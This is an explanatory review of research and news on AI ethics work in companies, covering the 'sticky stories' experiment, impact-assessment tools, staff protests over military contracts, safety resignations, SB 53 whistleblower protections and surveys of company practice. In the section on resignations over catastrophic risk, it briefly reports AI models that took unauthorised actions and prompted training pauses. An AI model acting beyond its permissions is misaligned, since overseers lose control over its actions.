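However, a system can still raise concerns when a particular question doesn't fit it. A team can justify saying there are "no concerns" only if someone has thought about who the system affects. Microsoft's template sensibly lets a team enter "N/A" for a fairness goal that doesn't apply, but a reviewer can't tell from that entry how much thought the team gave it. A one-sentence reason would help, such as "the logs contain no information about people", which is easy to check.

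Nahar and colleagues begin their paper with a fictional example of a harmless-looking system causing harm. A company uses AI to schedule lift maintenance. Only one employee, David, uses the accessible lift, so the system delays that lift's repairs in favour of busier ones, until the lift breaks down and traps him for hours. An engineer could easily have said that a maintenance schedule raises no fairness issues, since the data are about machines.

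### An experiment with stories of harm

A language model wrote the story about David. Nahar and colleagues wanted to know whether stories like it, written about a practitioner's own project, would make reluctant people think harder. They based the idea partly on a theory of adult learning in which people re-examine a belief after an experience that doesn't fit it. They also drew on *Made to Stick*, a business book about why people remember some ideas, and called their vivid stories "sticky stories".

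The researchers tested the idea on the 29 practitioners they sorted into five profiles. Each participant worked on two fairness goals from Microsoft's assessment guide, one about who gets resources and opportunities and the other about stereotyping, demeaning or erasing groups of people. Participants thought aloud as they listed possible harms from a system they had worked on.

Everyone did the first task without any stories. For the second, the researchers randomly gave each person either two ordinary stories or two vivid ones, making three conditions in total. They also randomized the order of the two fairness goals.

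To produce the ordinary stories, the researchers simply asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, for scenarios in which the system harms someone. The vivid stories were about the same length but took many more steps:

1. The participant described the system, its purpose and a typical use.
2. The program took a fixed list of harm types, such as unequal access to opportunities, and had the model list people the system might affect. These included people a developer would probably overlook, such as film producers in the case of a film recommender.
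3. The model added details such as age or ethnicity and wrote a story for each combination of harm and person.
4. It then rewrote the stories to be less predictable, with the earlier versions as examples of what to avoid.
5. The program grouped similar stories together and picked from the smallest groups, which were the most likely to contain something unusual.
6. One model made the stories more concrete and severe while another checked the result, for up to three rounds. The model then chose the two most severe.

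In a separate check on 240 stories about 15 applications, GPT-4o rated 99% of the vivid stories as severe and 78% as surprising, compared with 68% and 35% of the ordinary ones. It rated fewer of the vivid stories as relevant to the application (89%, compared with 98%) because some were too dramatic. These ratings are weak evidence because GPT-4o was judging its own stories, though they mostly matched a researcher's on a sample of 30.

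The vivid stories had a large effect on what participants did. The table gives averages per person.

| | Ordinary stories | Vivid stories |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes on first task (no stories) | 7.5 | 5.4 |
| Minutes on second task | 8.3 | 16.6 |
| Harms listed in first task | 1.46 | 1.31 |
| Harms listed in second task | 1.31 | 2.31 |
| New harm categories in second task | 0.31 | 1.38 |
| New harm subcategories in second task | 0.54 | 1.88 |

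A new category is a kind of harm that the person hadn't listed in the first task. The averages fit groups of 13 people with ordinary stories and 16 with vivid ones. If those were the group sizes, the ordinary-story group found 4 new categories in total and the vivid-story group found 22.

People given ordinary stories mostly skimmed them, and one asked whether it was all right to copy and paste a story as the answer. People given vivid stories tended to go through them one at a time and consider whether they could really happen. One participant, who worked on code generation, had spent two minutes on the first task and listed nothing. They called one vivid story "very implausible", but then accepted that a model could work worse on code written by people who don't use English.

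Six people left the list of harms blank in the first task. Five of them then got vivid stories, and all five added harms in the second task. The sixth got ordinary stories and added none. One of the five was a champion. A blank list therefore doesn't prove that someone is unwilling, because even a person who cares may need help thinking of harms.

The five champions did about equally well with either kind of story, although five people are too few to show much. Both people who openly rejected AI ethics work happened to get vivid stories, so the study can't show how they would have reacted to ordinary ones.

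### How far to trust the result

The task without stories always came first, so any change between the two tasks could partly reflect practice, tiredness or a different fairness goal. This makes it hard to tell how much stories help compared with no stories. The task order matters less for the comparison between vivid and ordinary stories, since both groups did the tasks in the same order.

The people who later got vivid stories spent about two minutes less on the first task than the other group, which makes the tripling of their time look more impressive. But they also spent twice as long as the other group on the second task, and the difference remained large when the researchers adjusted for each person's time on the first.

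The count of new categories also can't separate participants' own ideas from those they borrowed from the program's vivid stories. The program built these stories from a list of harm types, and the researchers classified participants' answers with a closely related list. A participant could therefore score a new category simply by adopting the harm in a story, though the recordings suggest that many people did more than this.

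Spending more time on a task isn't always better either, as Nahar and colleagues acknowledge, because the person may be confused. Participants were also thinking aloud in front of a researcher, which probably made them more thorough than they would be alone at work. The program chose stories for their severity rather than their likelihood, so a team could focus on preventing a dramatic but improbable accident while a common, less dramatic harm continues.

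The study measured a single session of about an hour. Two months later, the researchers emailed 25 of the participants, and nine replied. The six who had seen vivid stories all described some change, such as recruiting more varied people for data collection or adding safety checks before training a model. None of the three who had seen ordinary stories described a concrete change to a product. These anecdotes are encouraging, but they can't show that the effect lasts, because nobody checked the replies and people who have made changes are more likely to answer such an email.

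### Prompts inside the tools people use

Vivid stories mainly address the belief that ethics work is irrelevant. Other researchers have tried putting ethics work into the software that product staff already have open, to make it harder to overlook.

For *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation* (2022), Bhat, Coursey and colleagues built an extension for the notebooks in which data scientists write and test code. It shows a model card next to the code, explains what belongs in each section, links to good examples, and warns the user about empty sections before export. In a test with 16 people, three of the eight who had the extension wrote something about ethics, and none of the other eight did.

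This difference is promising but fragile. If three of the 16 were going to mention ethics anyway, chance would put all three in the group with the extension one time in ten. Two of the three only noted that the model used race and ethnicity. The extension also didn't help people fix the three errors the researchers had planted in the model card, as the group with it fixed nine in total and the other group ten. Bhat and colleagues point out that a laboratory is a poor place to test reminders, because they had just reminded everyone about model cards.

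The evidence is better for a tool that helps people imagine harms while they write instructions for a language model. In *Farsight* (2024), researchers randomly assigned 42 Google employees to use the full tool, a simpler version or a document that combined existing guidance. The full tool shows news reports of related AI failures and suggests uses, affected people and harms that the user can edit.

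Participants listed harms without help before and after they used their aid. On average, those who had used the full tool listed 2.4 more harms afterwards, and those who had used the simpler version listed 3 more. The number barely changed for those who had used the document. This goes further than the story experiment, because participants had to think of the later harms without the tool in front of them. Many also switched from starting with technical faults to starting with who would use the feature and for what.

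People with experience in responsible AI rated the extra harms as no more likely or severe than the earlier ones. But the raters agreed only slightly more than chance would predict, so their scores could easily have missed a real difference. The participants were also volunteers, many of them from mailing lists about AI. Nahar and colleagues fairly criticize studies like this one for not checking how motivated participants already were. A tool that helps interested volunteers might not help the data scientist who skips the fairness section.

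### Games and training

Some researchers have turned ethics work into a game. In Judgment Call, designed by Stephanie Ballard and colleagues, a product team writes imaginary reviews from people who had good or bad experiences with its product. Games can get people talking, but Nahar and colleagues cite education research in which motivation fell once the novelty wore off. David Gray Widder and colleagues, who studied one of these games, argued that discussing a hypothetical situation was unlikely to change what people did at work. The vivid stories are also fictional and novel, so their effect could fade in the same way, though they have the advantage of being about the participant's actual project.

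Many of the papers that Deng and colleagues reviewed recommend training. Some call for more ethics in computer science degrees, and others for mentors and groups of colleagues who help one another on the job. Training is a sensible answer to a lack of skill, but there is little evidence that it changes the minds of people who think the work is irrelevant, and the company that Nahar and colleagues observed had already trained its staff.

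Training probably works best after something has made a person want it. In the story experiment, one data scientist read a vivid story and said that not knowing such a thing could happen was "not good" for someone in that job. Someone who has just noticed a gap in their knowledge is likely to get more out of a course on fairness measures than someone whose manager sent them.

### Rewards and sanctions

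A company can also reward staff for doing ethics work or punish them for neglecting it. In *Exploring the Impact of Rewards on Developers' Proactive AI Accountability Behavior*, Nguyen, Lins and colleagues (2024) use self-determination theory to predict the effects of each. They expect rewards to make developers feel more competent and, if no pressure is attached, freer, so that they explain and document their decisions without being asked. They expect sanctions to do the opposite. They planned to test these predictions on AI developers but had no results to report.

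The reward they favour is a bounty, a payment for finding and reporting a flaw. Twitter tried this in 2021 with a competition to find bias in one of its algorithms. Bounties are attractive because they reward people for finding problems rather than completing forms. Paying a product team for flaws in its own system is riskier, because the team could earn more by leaving flaws in and finding them later. Bounties therefore suit outsiders and other teams better.

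Sanctions at least get staff to fill in forms, as the developer who was waiting for a mandate made clear, but they may not get staff to think about their answers. Seven participants in the story experiment did ethics work mainly because their companies enforced it. Of these, the three who got ordinary stories listed superficial harms and routine fixes, and one of them asked, "is this the end of it?" The four who got vivid stories thought more about the risks and their own part in them. The groups are tiny, but they suggest that a company could require staff to fill in the form and use something more interesting, such as vivid stories, to get them to think about it.

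### Tools that reduce the effort

If staff avoid ethics work because it takes too long, automating some of it could help. *RiskRAG* (2025) presents a system that automatically writes a report on a model's risks. The researchers showed 50 AI developers one of these reports and the risk sections of the model's existing card, and asked them to consider uses such as a chatbot that helps filter job applications. The developers rated the automatic report higher on every measure. However, the existing cards may have been a weak comparison, since Bhat and colleagues found that most teams with public model cards failed to document their models properly. The ratings also don't measure whether anyone would build a model differently after reading the report.

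*Privy* (2025) describes a tool that helps practitioners assess privacy risks. Suggestions from a language model improved the assessments, but some practitioners worried that they would think less for themselves. One deliberately wrote down ideas before looking at the suggestions. Another warned that less experienced colleagues might accept whatever looked good.

The danger is surely greater with people who want to avoid the work, because they can submit a draft unread instead of using it as a starting point. The participant who wanted to copy and paste a story would presumably have liked to do this. Reviewers would then see longer and more polished forms and find it harder to tell who had thought about the system.

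Help from AI also seems weakest where mistakes could be most serious. Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026), in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, ran ten workshops in which 54 people assessed AI systems in teams, with or without AI help. The help improved assessments of a chatbot companion but made little difference to the quality of assessments of a system for allocating donated kidneys, which takes specialist knowledge.

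Participants in these workshops used the AI less when thinking of harms than when organising them and planning what to do. Govers and colleagues recommend that the AI give only hints at the start, and only when a team is stuck, and that it otherwise help with tedious tasks. This would save time on the parts of an impact assessment that need the least judgement. It could also suit reluctant staff, who would have less paperwork but would still have to think about who might get hurt.

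### A fuller form and a safer product

All these experiments measured how people filled in a form, what they wrote or what they thought of a tool. None followed a product to see whether it harmed fewer people. To make a product less harmful, someone has to notice a real harm, find a fix that works, and get the time and permission to build it. Vivid stories and prompts mainly help people notice harms.

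An invented example shows how much the later steps matter. Suppose 100 teams are each about to release a product with a serious flaw. Without stories, 20 teams notice the flaw, and with stories, 40 do. If only one in four of the teams that notice can get a delay to fix it, stories raise the number of fixed products from 5 to 10. If the company gave every team that noticed a flaw time to fix it, 20 products would be fixed without stories and 40 with them.

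A company where staff ignore their ethics forms should therefore find out why before it buys a tool. Stories are easy to try with a team that sees no concerns, but they won't help a team that has already listed the right harms and can't move its launch date. They could even make things worse for that team, because its members would then know exactly what they were releasing.

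## When do staff oppose their employer on ethical grounds?

A team that has found a serious harm but can't get permission to fix it can drop the matter or start to oppose its employer. Staff are more likely to oppose their employer when they object to the product itself or to the customer, because no technical fix will resolve those objections. How far they go depends largely on how much they can risk losing.

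### What engineers object to

In *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) asked software engineers whether they had ever had ethical concerns about a system they worked on, and left "ethical" undefined. Between May and August 2022, 115 people answered, and 21 of them also gave interviews. Military uses came up most often (17 people), followed by privacy (14), advertising (13) and surveillance of workers or citizens (11).

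The researchers deliberately recruited people who had concerns, using Twitter, programming forums and a developer meetup, so the study can't show how common such concerns are. Most respondents lived in North America or Europe. Only one interviewee worked for a very large technology company at the time, which makes the study a useful supplement to research on Google and Microsoft. IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) describes a separate survey of 421 developers by researchers in Oslo, in which over half had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company, though this doesn't mean they opposed it.

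What happened to a concern depended heavily on how much of the business it called into question. One engineer reported a possible error in software that simulated the safety of construction cranes. Nobody at the company wanted a crane to fall over, so it investigated at once and found a data-entry mistake. Another engineer worked on fraud prevention at a payday lender. He had no problem with his own work but objected to the lending. He saw no point in raising this with the founders because it would have meant asking them to close the company.

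### From asking to leaving

Most people start by asking for a change, which is easy to do but depends on a manager's willingness to spend time or money on it. One engineer's boss wanted an app to track workers' locations at all times. The engineer suggested switching the tracking off whenever workers left the site. The boss agreed that the company shouldn't monitor people's comings and goings, but said the fix was too much work. Another engineer was worried that a facial recognition project could lead to surveillance. He argued that the team was too small for the original plan, and persuaded his managers to build a tool that only checks whether two pictures show the same person.

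Staff can refuse a task quietly or openly. One respondent deliberately built a poor version of a system for getting past spam filters. This is fairly safe for the engineer, but managers never learn that anyone objects. Others asked to move to another project, which usually requires seniority and an employer with other projects to offer. One company's policy allowed all staff, even junior engineers, to refuse work on military software.

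Staff who give their employer an open ultimatum put their jobs at risk. An engineer on hospital software refused to rush out an update that he thought could endanger patients, and told his manager to discipline or fire him. Management reconsidered whether it needed the update. Another engineer objected to rounding off map coordinates in a way that would wrongly deny some people insurance. The client told him she didn't care, his manager threatened to fire him, and he quit.

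Staff have more influence when several of them refuse together, because a company can't easily replace them all. But they have to find one another first, and one interviewee who had tried to organise a union found himself doing it alone.

Resignation was typically a last resort, and its effect on the project varied. One respondent turned down a contract and then learned that the company had hired someone else. He thought he might have done more good by taking the contract and doing the job badly. In another case, a contractor resigned and the client then cancelled the project. The contractor thought his departure had made the consulting firm look unable to manage the work.

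Few people in the study considered going to the authorities. One engineer collected documents about a system he expected to break the law, intending to take them to the FBI, but didn't go through with it.

Money affected all these choices. Respondents found it easier to act if they had savings or no dependants, and one could afford to because he had received a life insurance payment after his father's death. Immigrants on employer-sponsored American visas may have to leave the country if they don't find another job quickly. Some also feared for their reputation. After one interviewee in the aid sector raised a concern, a director told them that the sector was small and their career in it was pretty much over.

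Company culture had less predictable effects. Trust made it easier for some people to speak up, while others found a friendly boss harder to confront. One interviewee said working remotely helped because he cared less about his manager's opinion. The stress could be severe even for people who acted. The engineer who quit over the insurance software had left several jobs on ethical grounds, and was once so distressed that he vomited in the car park before work.

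### Who feels able to intervene?

Olson, Fischer and colleagues (2025) surveyed 217 software practitioners for *Who Speaks for Ethics?* through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. In August 2024 they accepted anyone with software experience, and in January 2025 they recruited more women, people of colour and people from the Global South. Of the 181 who answered the question, 68 (38%) said their employer had at some point asked them to contribute to software they considered unethical.

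The researchers put the question about intervening only to the 123 respondents who had reported ethical issues in their employer's software. Of the 121 who answered, 30 (25%) said they could rarely or never intervene when they noticed a problem. Those 30 are 14% of the whole sample, but the survey can't show whether the respondents who weren't asked would have been able to intervene.

When asked how often they had given senior colleagues their views, 23 of 122 people in the study (also 19%) answered "rarely" or "never". Olson and colleagues describe this group in their discussion as uncertain whether senior colleagues would consider their concerns, but people also stay silent out of fear or lack of interest. Speaking up didn't guarantee a result, since 31 of 116 people (27%) said their views rarely or never influenced the product.

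Women were more likely than men to share their views with senior colleagues and to feel that the company valued them. Black respondents were more likely than white respondents to feel valued and to say that their views had influenced the product. Answers about the ability to intervene differed by nationality and country of residence.

These results seem to contradict the interviews by Ali and colleagues, in which people from marginalised groups described greater risks. The difference may be geographical. The clearest contrast in Olson and colleagues' survey was between white men from the Global North and Black women from the Global South, two groups that each made up about 28% of the sample. The sample included 72 South Africans, and Olson and colleagues suggest that South African companies consult their staff more widely, partly because of *ubuntu*, a philosophy that stresses communal responsibility.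 They didn't measure this, and race, sex and country overlapped too much in the sample to separate their effects. The survey therefore doesn't show that a Black woman at an American company finds it easier to object than her white male colleagues do.

### Project Maven and Timnit Gebru

The best-known success for protesting staff came in 2018 at Google, which was helping the Pentagon use AI to analyse drone footage. The programme, Project Maven, was part of the military's targeting work. About 4,000 employees signed a petition against the contract and several resigned. Google's leaders resisted at first but then decided not to renew the contract, according to *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026). Google also published AI principles that ruled out weapons and surveillance that violates international norms.

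The protesters had asked for something specific that Google could do without changing its main business. Their success was limited because Google remained free to withdraw its new principles, and in February 2025 it removed the pledge on weapons and surveillance.

In 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, was trying to publish a paper on the environmental costs and biases of ever larger language models. Her managers wanted her to withdraw it or remove her name. She set conditions and said she would arrange a date to leave if Google did not meet them. Google ended her employment at once, saying it had accepted her resignation, while she said it had fired her. *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor* (2024) treats her departure as a firing, perhaps the most prominent in the field. Many colleagues protested, but Google did not take her back. The paper came out in 2021.

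Thousands of people at Google supported each of these protests. But the company could end the Maven dispute by giving up one contract, whereas Gebru was challenging its control over what its researchers published about a technology it was building. Her ultimatum also gave managers the option of letting her go, which they took.

### Military contracts in 2025 and 2026

In 2025, a group of current and former Microsoft employees campaigned for the company to end its contracts with the Israeli military. Microsoft dismissed several employees who had disrupted company events or occupied an executive's office. In August, the Guardian reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. The next month, Microsoft cut off the unit's access to some services but kept other contracts with Israel. The protesters got part of what they wanted,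 but Microsoft credited the Guardian's reporting, so it is hard to say how much the protests contributed.

The largest disputes of 2026 began when the Pentagon pressed AI companies to let it use their models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused because it wanted to rule out fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon then ordered the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products, and Anthropic challenged part of this response in court. OpenAI accepted terms similar to those Anthropic had rejected. Its staff objected, customers boycotted ChatGPT and at least one senior employee resigned. Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologised for a deal that had looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it.

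At Google, close to 600 employees signed an open letter after news leaked of a likely deal with the Pentagon. IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* reports that the signatories included directors and vice-presidents, and that the letter called on Google to "reject any classified workloads". Google signed the deal anyway in April 2026. The contract says that Google's AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but legal experts told Nolan that nothing in it obliges the Pentagon to comply. Google told staff in a memo that it "proudly" worked with the American military and would continue to.

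The letter eventually gathered around 1,000 signatures, according to a researcher at Google DeepMind. Google's parent company had about 90,000 employees in mid-2018 and about 190,000 at the end of 2025, so the share who signed fell from over 4% for Maven to about 0.5% for this letter. The same researcher said that many staff hadn't heard of the letter or the contract, because Google never clearly told them it was negotiating a contract, so not signing doesn't imply approval.

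Current and former employees gave Nolan several reasons why staff had lost influence since 2018. Layoffs and the prospect of automation have made engineers easier to replace. After Maven, Google closed many internal mailing lists and the internal social network that staff had used to organise. Google could point out that OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted similar terms, and the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic showed that refusing could be expensive.

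OpenAI's response suggests that public pressure could still change a contract. One legal expert said the published part of OpenAI's agreement seemed to guarantee some protection against domestic mass surveillance, which Google's did not. But OpenAI had published only a small part of its contract, and its customers were protesting as well as its staff.

Several people left Google over its military work. A director resigned by June, saying that management had "lost its moral compass" (Collins, 2026, *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass*). Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London who had joined to work on AI for electricity grids, resigned in October. She had begun to doubt her role when she learned about Google's contract with the Israeli government, and after the Pentagon deal she used sick leave and holiday to stop working (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest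 of Pentagon Contract*).

Liguori told the BBC that people at Google were afraid of retaliation, and that in principle she could never criticise the company, even after leaving. Andreas Kirsch, an AI researcher who resigned from Google DeepMind the same month, said that Google seemed to have no power to veto how the Pentagon used its AI. Google replied that it reviewed public-sector contracts against its AI principles, that staff had safe channels for raising concerns, and that its policies prohibited retaliation. The Chinese news site Guancha relayed this reply along with the interviews. Staff could still be afraid to speak even if these channels and policies exist.

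### A union at Google DeepMind

Some staff at Google DeepMind's London office have tried to replace one-off letters with a permanent right to negotiate. In May 2026 they asked Google to recognise two unions, the Communication Workers Union and Unite. They want Google to stop the American and Israeli militaries using its AI and to restore its old pledge on weapons (Nolan, 2026, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*). They also want an independent ethics body and an individual right to refuse work on moral grounds.

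The union reported 98% support, but only CWU members had voted, as Google pointed out. In November, after talks about voluntary recognition failed, the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the British body that handles such disputes. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which summarises a WIRED report, quotes a CWU officer as saying that management had treated the talks as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Google DeepMind replied that it had acted in good faith and listened to staff who wanted a union and those who opposed one.

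The staff who oppose the union have said little in public, so it is unclear how many there are or whether they support the military contracts. Someone could dislike the contracts and still not want a union to negotiate their pay. A ballot would at least measure support for the union. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reported on 1 December that a ballot covering about 1,200 people was coming soon. Organisers hoped that more than half would vote.

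Stan (2026), in *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*, reports that a new right of access to workplaces under British law also led Google to let another union, Prospect, recruit at its British offices. This partly makes up for the loss of internal mailing lists, because staff can meet a recruiter at work instead of having to find one another online.

The right to refuse would help individuals more directly than the union's other demands. A junior engineer could turn down a weapons project without resigning or needing a sympathetic manager. Google could still give the work to someone else, so refusals would stop the project only if they came from enough people with scarce skills.

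### Resignations over catastrophic risk

Other staff have left because they fear AI companies are building something they can't control. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that researchers responsible for safety guardrails at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly left their jobs within about a week of each other in February 2026. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of research on training AI models there and at OpenAI. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. In his view, OpenAI's staff hadn't fully absorbed what was at stake, while Anthropic's understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first".

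Two colleagues who remained at Anthropic publicly supported parts of a departing researcher's warnings (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He also said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that senior employees were more worried than junior ones. He said companies continued developing AI because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

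Team leaders rarely say such things about their employer's central project and keep their jobs. Their statements make it hard to dismiss Coxon as a disgruntled former employee. But they agreed more with his description of the danger than with his decision to leave. Someone can believe the race is reckless and still think a company is better with worried people in it than without them.

Public warnings often contain no specific demand, so it is hard to tell whether they have worked. In a more concrete letter in July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called for tools that could be used to slow the automation of AI development. Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training, partly in response to such concerns, while they investigated models that had taken unauthorised actions. Yet OpenAI began training a significantly more powerful model on 28 August.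 Staff were still worried in November, when Axios reported that many at both companies doubted that their strongest internal models could be released safely.

The two groups of dissenters want different things, so a company can satisfy one and still lose people from the other. Anthropic turned down the Pentagon's terms, as many protesters at Google had wanted their own employer to do. Coxon resigned anyway because he objected to the race to build more powerful AI.

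### What California's law protects

California's SB 53 protects certain employees of frontier developers from being fired or sued for reporting a danger. A developer may not punish them for a protected report, or use a contract or policy to prevent one. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate or fix the problem.

The employee may be wrong, but must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the act's rules on safety frameworks and incident reports. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report. In court, the employee must show that the report contributed to the punishment. The developer must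 then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have punished the employee anyway for legitimate reasons.

These protections apply only to employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety researcher qualifies, but a product engineer who finds the same evidence may not. Outside contractors are not covered.

The definition of catastrophic risk is also narrow. It covers a risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as an attack with a biological weapon. A CV-screening tool that rejects thousands of qualified women would not meet this definition. The definition excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so the act would do little for someone at Google who objected to the Pentagon contract.

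Finally, the act doesn't protect disclosures to journalists or the public, like Coxon's post or Liguori's interview with the BBC. One reason is that a frontier company may hold information that would help someone build a weapon. But the act gives employees no protected next step if the authorities ignore their report. California's general whistleblower law covers more employees, but it mainly protects reports of suspected lawbreaking, and much of what staff object to is legal.

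### Is it better to leave or stay?

The case for staying is that a company can replace the people who leave, probably with people who mind less. Their colleagues lose an ally, and fewer people resist the next questionable contract. Widder and colleagues mention Palantir, whose chief executive said some of his favourite employees had left over its work for American immigration enforcement, though the contract continued.

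In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Alex Turner, a research scientist who left the company in June 2026, describes months of effort to stop the deal from inside. He sent a 25-page proposal with contract terms and oversight mechanisms to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who passed it to senior policy staff. They never answered him. Turner writes in *Why I left Google DeepMind* that he also organised a petition asking Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, to fight the deal. More than 250 DeepMind employees signed it.

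Dean had already pledged in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons, and he signed a court brief in support of Anthropic. Turner wanted him to go further and threaten to resign, because losing him would have been a disaster for Google. Turner guesses that Dean never made the threat, and argues that it could have stopped the deal. He also thinks the contract shows that the idea that ethical people should stay at a company to steer it is wrong, since those who stayed didn't win a single binding restriction.

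An invented example shows why Turner concentrated on one person. Suppose a contract is worth £30 million to a company, and replacing an ordinary specialist costs £1 million. If 20 specialists threaten to resign and managers think each is 40% likely to leave, the expected loss is 20 × 0.4 × £1 million = £8 million, so the company keeps the contract. With 100 specialists, the expected loss is £40 million, and the company should give the contract up. The expected loss is also £40 million if managers think there is a 40% chance of losing a single star whose departure would cost £100 million. But if they think the star is only 20% likely to leave, the expected loss falls to £20 million and the company keeps the contract.

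Credibility therefore matters as much as talent. Turner argues that if people sign a pledge and then stay when the company crosses the line, managers learn to ignore the next pledge. A resignation can make the remaining staff's threats more believable, but the person who leaves loses their influence. In August, Turner added a note to *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026) saying that Dean had since left Google. No public information linked his departure to the Pentagon deal, and by then the contract was months old.

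Turner's argument has weaknesses. He infers what Dean did from the terms of the contract, and he can't know what Google would have signed without its internal critics. One failure doesn't prove that staying never works. A commenter on *Why I left Google DeepMind* suggested that a company could agree to a government's demands and then quietly fail to deliver. Turner replied that this contract left little room for that, because Google had given up any veto and agreed to adjust its safety filters on request.

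A few researchers seem to have the kind of influence that Turner hoped Dean would use. International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (2026), relaying an Axios report, says that competition has pushed some pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars. Researchers this scarce can criticise their employers in public and push executives towards stronger safety measures. They can also afford to leave, although their shares in the company give them a reason to stay.

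Most staff have neither scarce skills nor enough savings. If one of them resigns alone, the product is unlikely to change, though resigning may still be the right choice for someone who can't do the work in good conscience. They would probably have more effect by staying long enough to organise, agreeing on one demand the company could meet, and making clear before the company decides how many of them would refuse to do the work.

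## Do companies with AI ethics practices develop AI differently?

Staff at companies with AI ethics policies and committed leaders report doing more AI ethics work. There is much less evidence that these companies' products differ, and almost none that the products harm fewer people.

One way to compare the evidence is to rank the possible results of an ethics programme by how directly they concern the people a product affects. The table does this for the CV-screening tool.

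| Outcome | Example | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Having a policy | The company publishes a fairness principle | The document |
| Performing a task | A data scientist compares shortlisting rates for men and women | Test records, or an observer |
| Changing the product | The team retrains the model to close a gap | The model before and after |
| Reducing harm | More qualified women get interviews | Results for applicants, compared with those of a similar tool that had no review |

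A company can achieve any of these without the next. The first two are far easier to study, because a survey can cover them in a couple of questions, while studying the last two requires access to products and the people they affect.

### Which start-ups adopt principles?

For *Ethical AI Development*, Bessen, Impink and Seamans (2022) surveyed start-ups around the world that build AI products. The survey ran from January to March 2021, and 225 of the 3,790 firms contacted (6%) replied. Of the 160 firms in the main analysis, 93 (58%) had ethical AI principles.

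Start-ups that shared data with a large technology firm were 23 percentage points more likely to have AI ethics principles, after adjustments for size and location. Those that had dealt with the GDPR, the European Union's privacy law, were 24 points more likely. A partner such as Microsoft or Google may press a start-up to adopt principles to limit its own liability, or it may prefer start-ups that already have them. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

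The results on investors are inconsistent. Bessen and colleagues report in their abstract that firms with later-stage institutional funding were more likely to have principles, but in one of their main regressions, such firms were 25 percentage points less likely to have them. The positive result comes only from a model that combines two measures of funding, so it's safer to draw no conclusion about investors.

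The low response rate is a bigger problem. Bessen and colleagues adjusted for the age and location of the firms that replied, but could not adjust for founders who replied because they cared about ethics.

The 58% figure also predates ChatGPT and most AI laws. By 2024, two surveys that Deng and colleagues reviewed found that practitioners broadly agreed their companies had responsible AI policies. As these policies become standard, outsiders can learn less about a company from knowing it has one.

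### Do policies go with more ethics work?

Engineers and ethics staff often treat product managers as the people they have to convince, so in *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026) studied what helps product managers use generative AI responsibly. They interviewed 25 product managers in the United States and surveyed 303 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. About half of those surveyed were product managers, and another 24% worked in product marketing.

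When asked which activities on a list they had done, 47% said they had considered and protected data privacy, and 43% said they had taken ethics training. Fewer had tested for fairness (30%), audited a generative AI tool (25%) or done adversarial testing (14%), in which people try to make a system misbehave. One in five had done none of the listed activities.

Smith and colleagues then examined how each practice related to conditions at the respondent's company, controlling for company size and industry. All eight practices were more common where respondents reported committed leaders, responsible AI principles or a policy on generative AI. The table gives the smallest and largest odds ratios for each condition.

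| Condition | Smallest odds ratio | Largest odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership commitment | 1.94 | 4.42 |
| Principles | 1.83 (data privacy) | 7.06 (ethics training) |
| Policy on generative AI | 2.20 (audits) | 14.44 (adversarial testing) |

These figures are odds ratios, which compare odds rather than probabilities. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The ratios are easy to misread, and Smith and colleagues themselves describe some practices as "up to fourteen times more likely".

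If 20% of people without committed leaders carry out a practice, their odds are 0.20/0.80 = 0.25. An odds ratio of 4.42 raises the odds to 0.25 × 4.42 = 1.105, which is a probability of 1.105/2.105, or about 52%. The practice is therefore 2.6 times as common among people with committed leaders. Multiplying 20% by 4.42 would wrongly give 88%. With the largest odds ratio, 14.44, the same mistake would turn a starting rate of 10% into an impossible 144%, when the correct answer is about 62%.

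These differences are large even when read correctly. But only about 43 of the 303 respondents had done adversarial testing, so the 14.44 figure depends on a small number of people and could easily be much too high.

Clear incentives, such as rewards for responsible work, were also associated with most of the practices. The association was not statistically significant for protecting privacy or for documenting data or models. Smith and colleagues conclude that individuals can do these less demanding tasks without much support, while audits and bias tests need the organisation's support. This is plausible, but a survey of 303 people could easily miss a modest effect of incentives on privacy protection and documentation.

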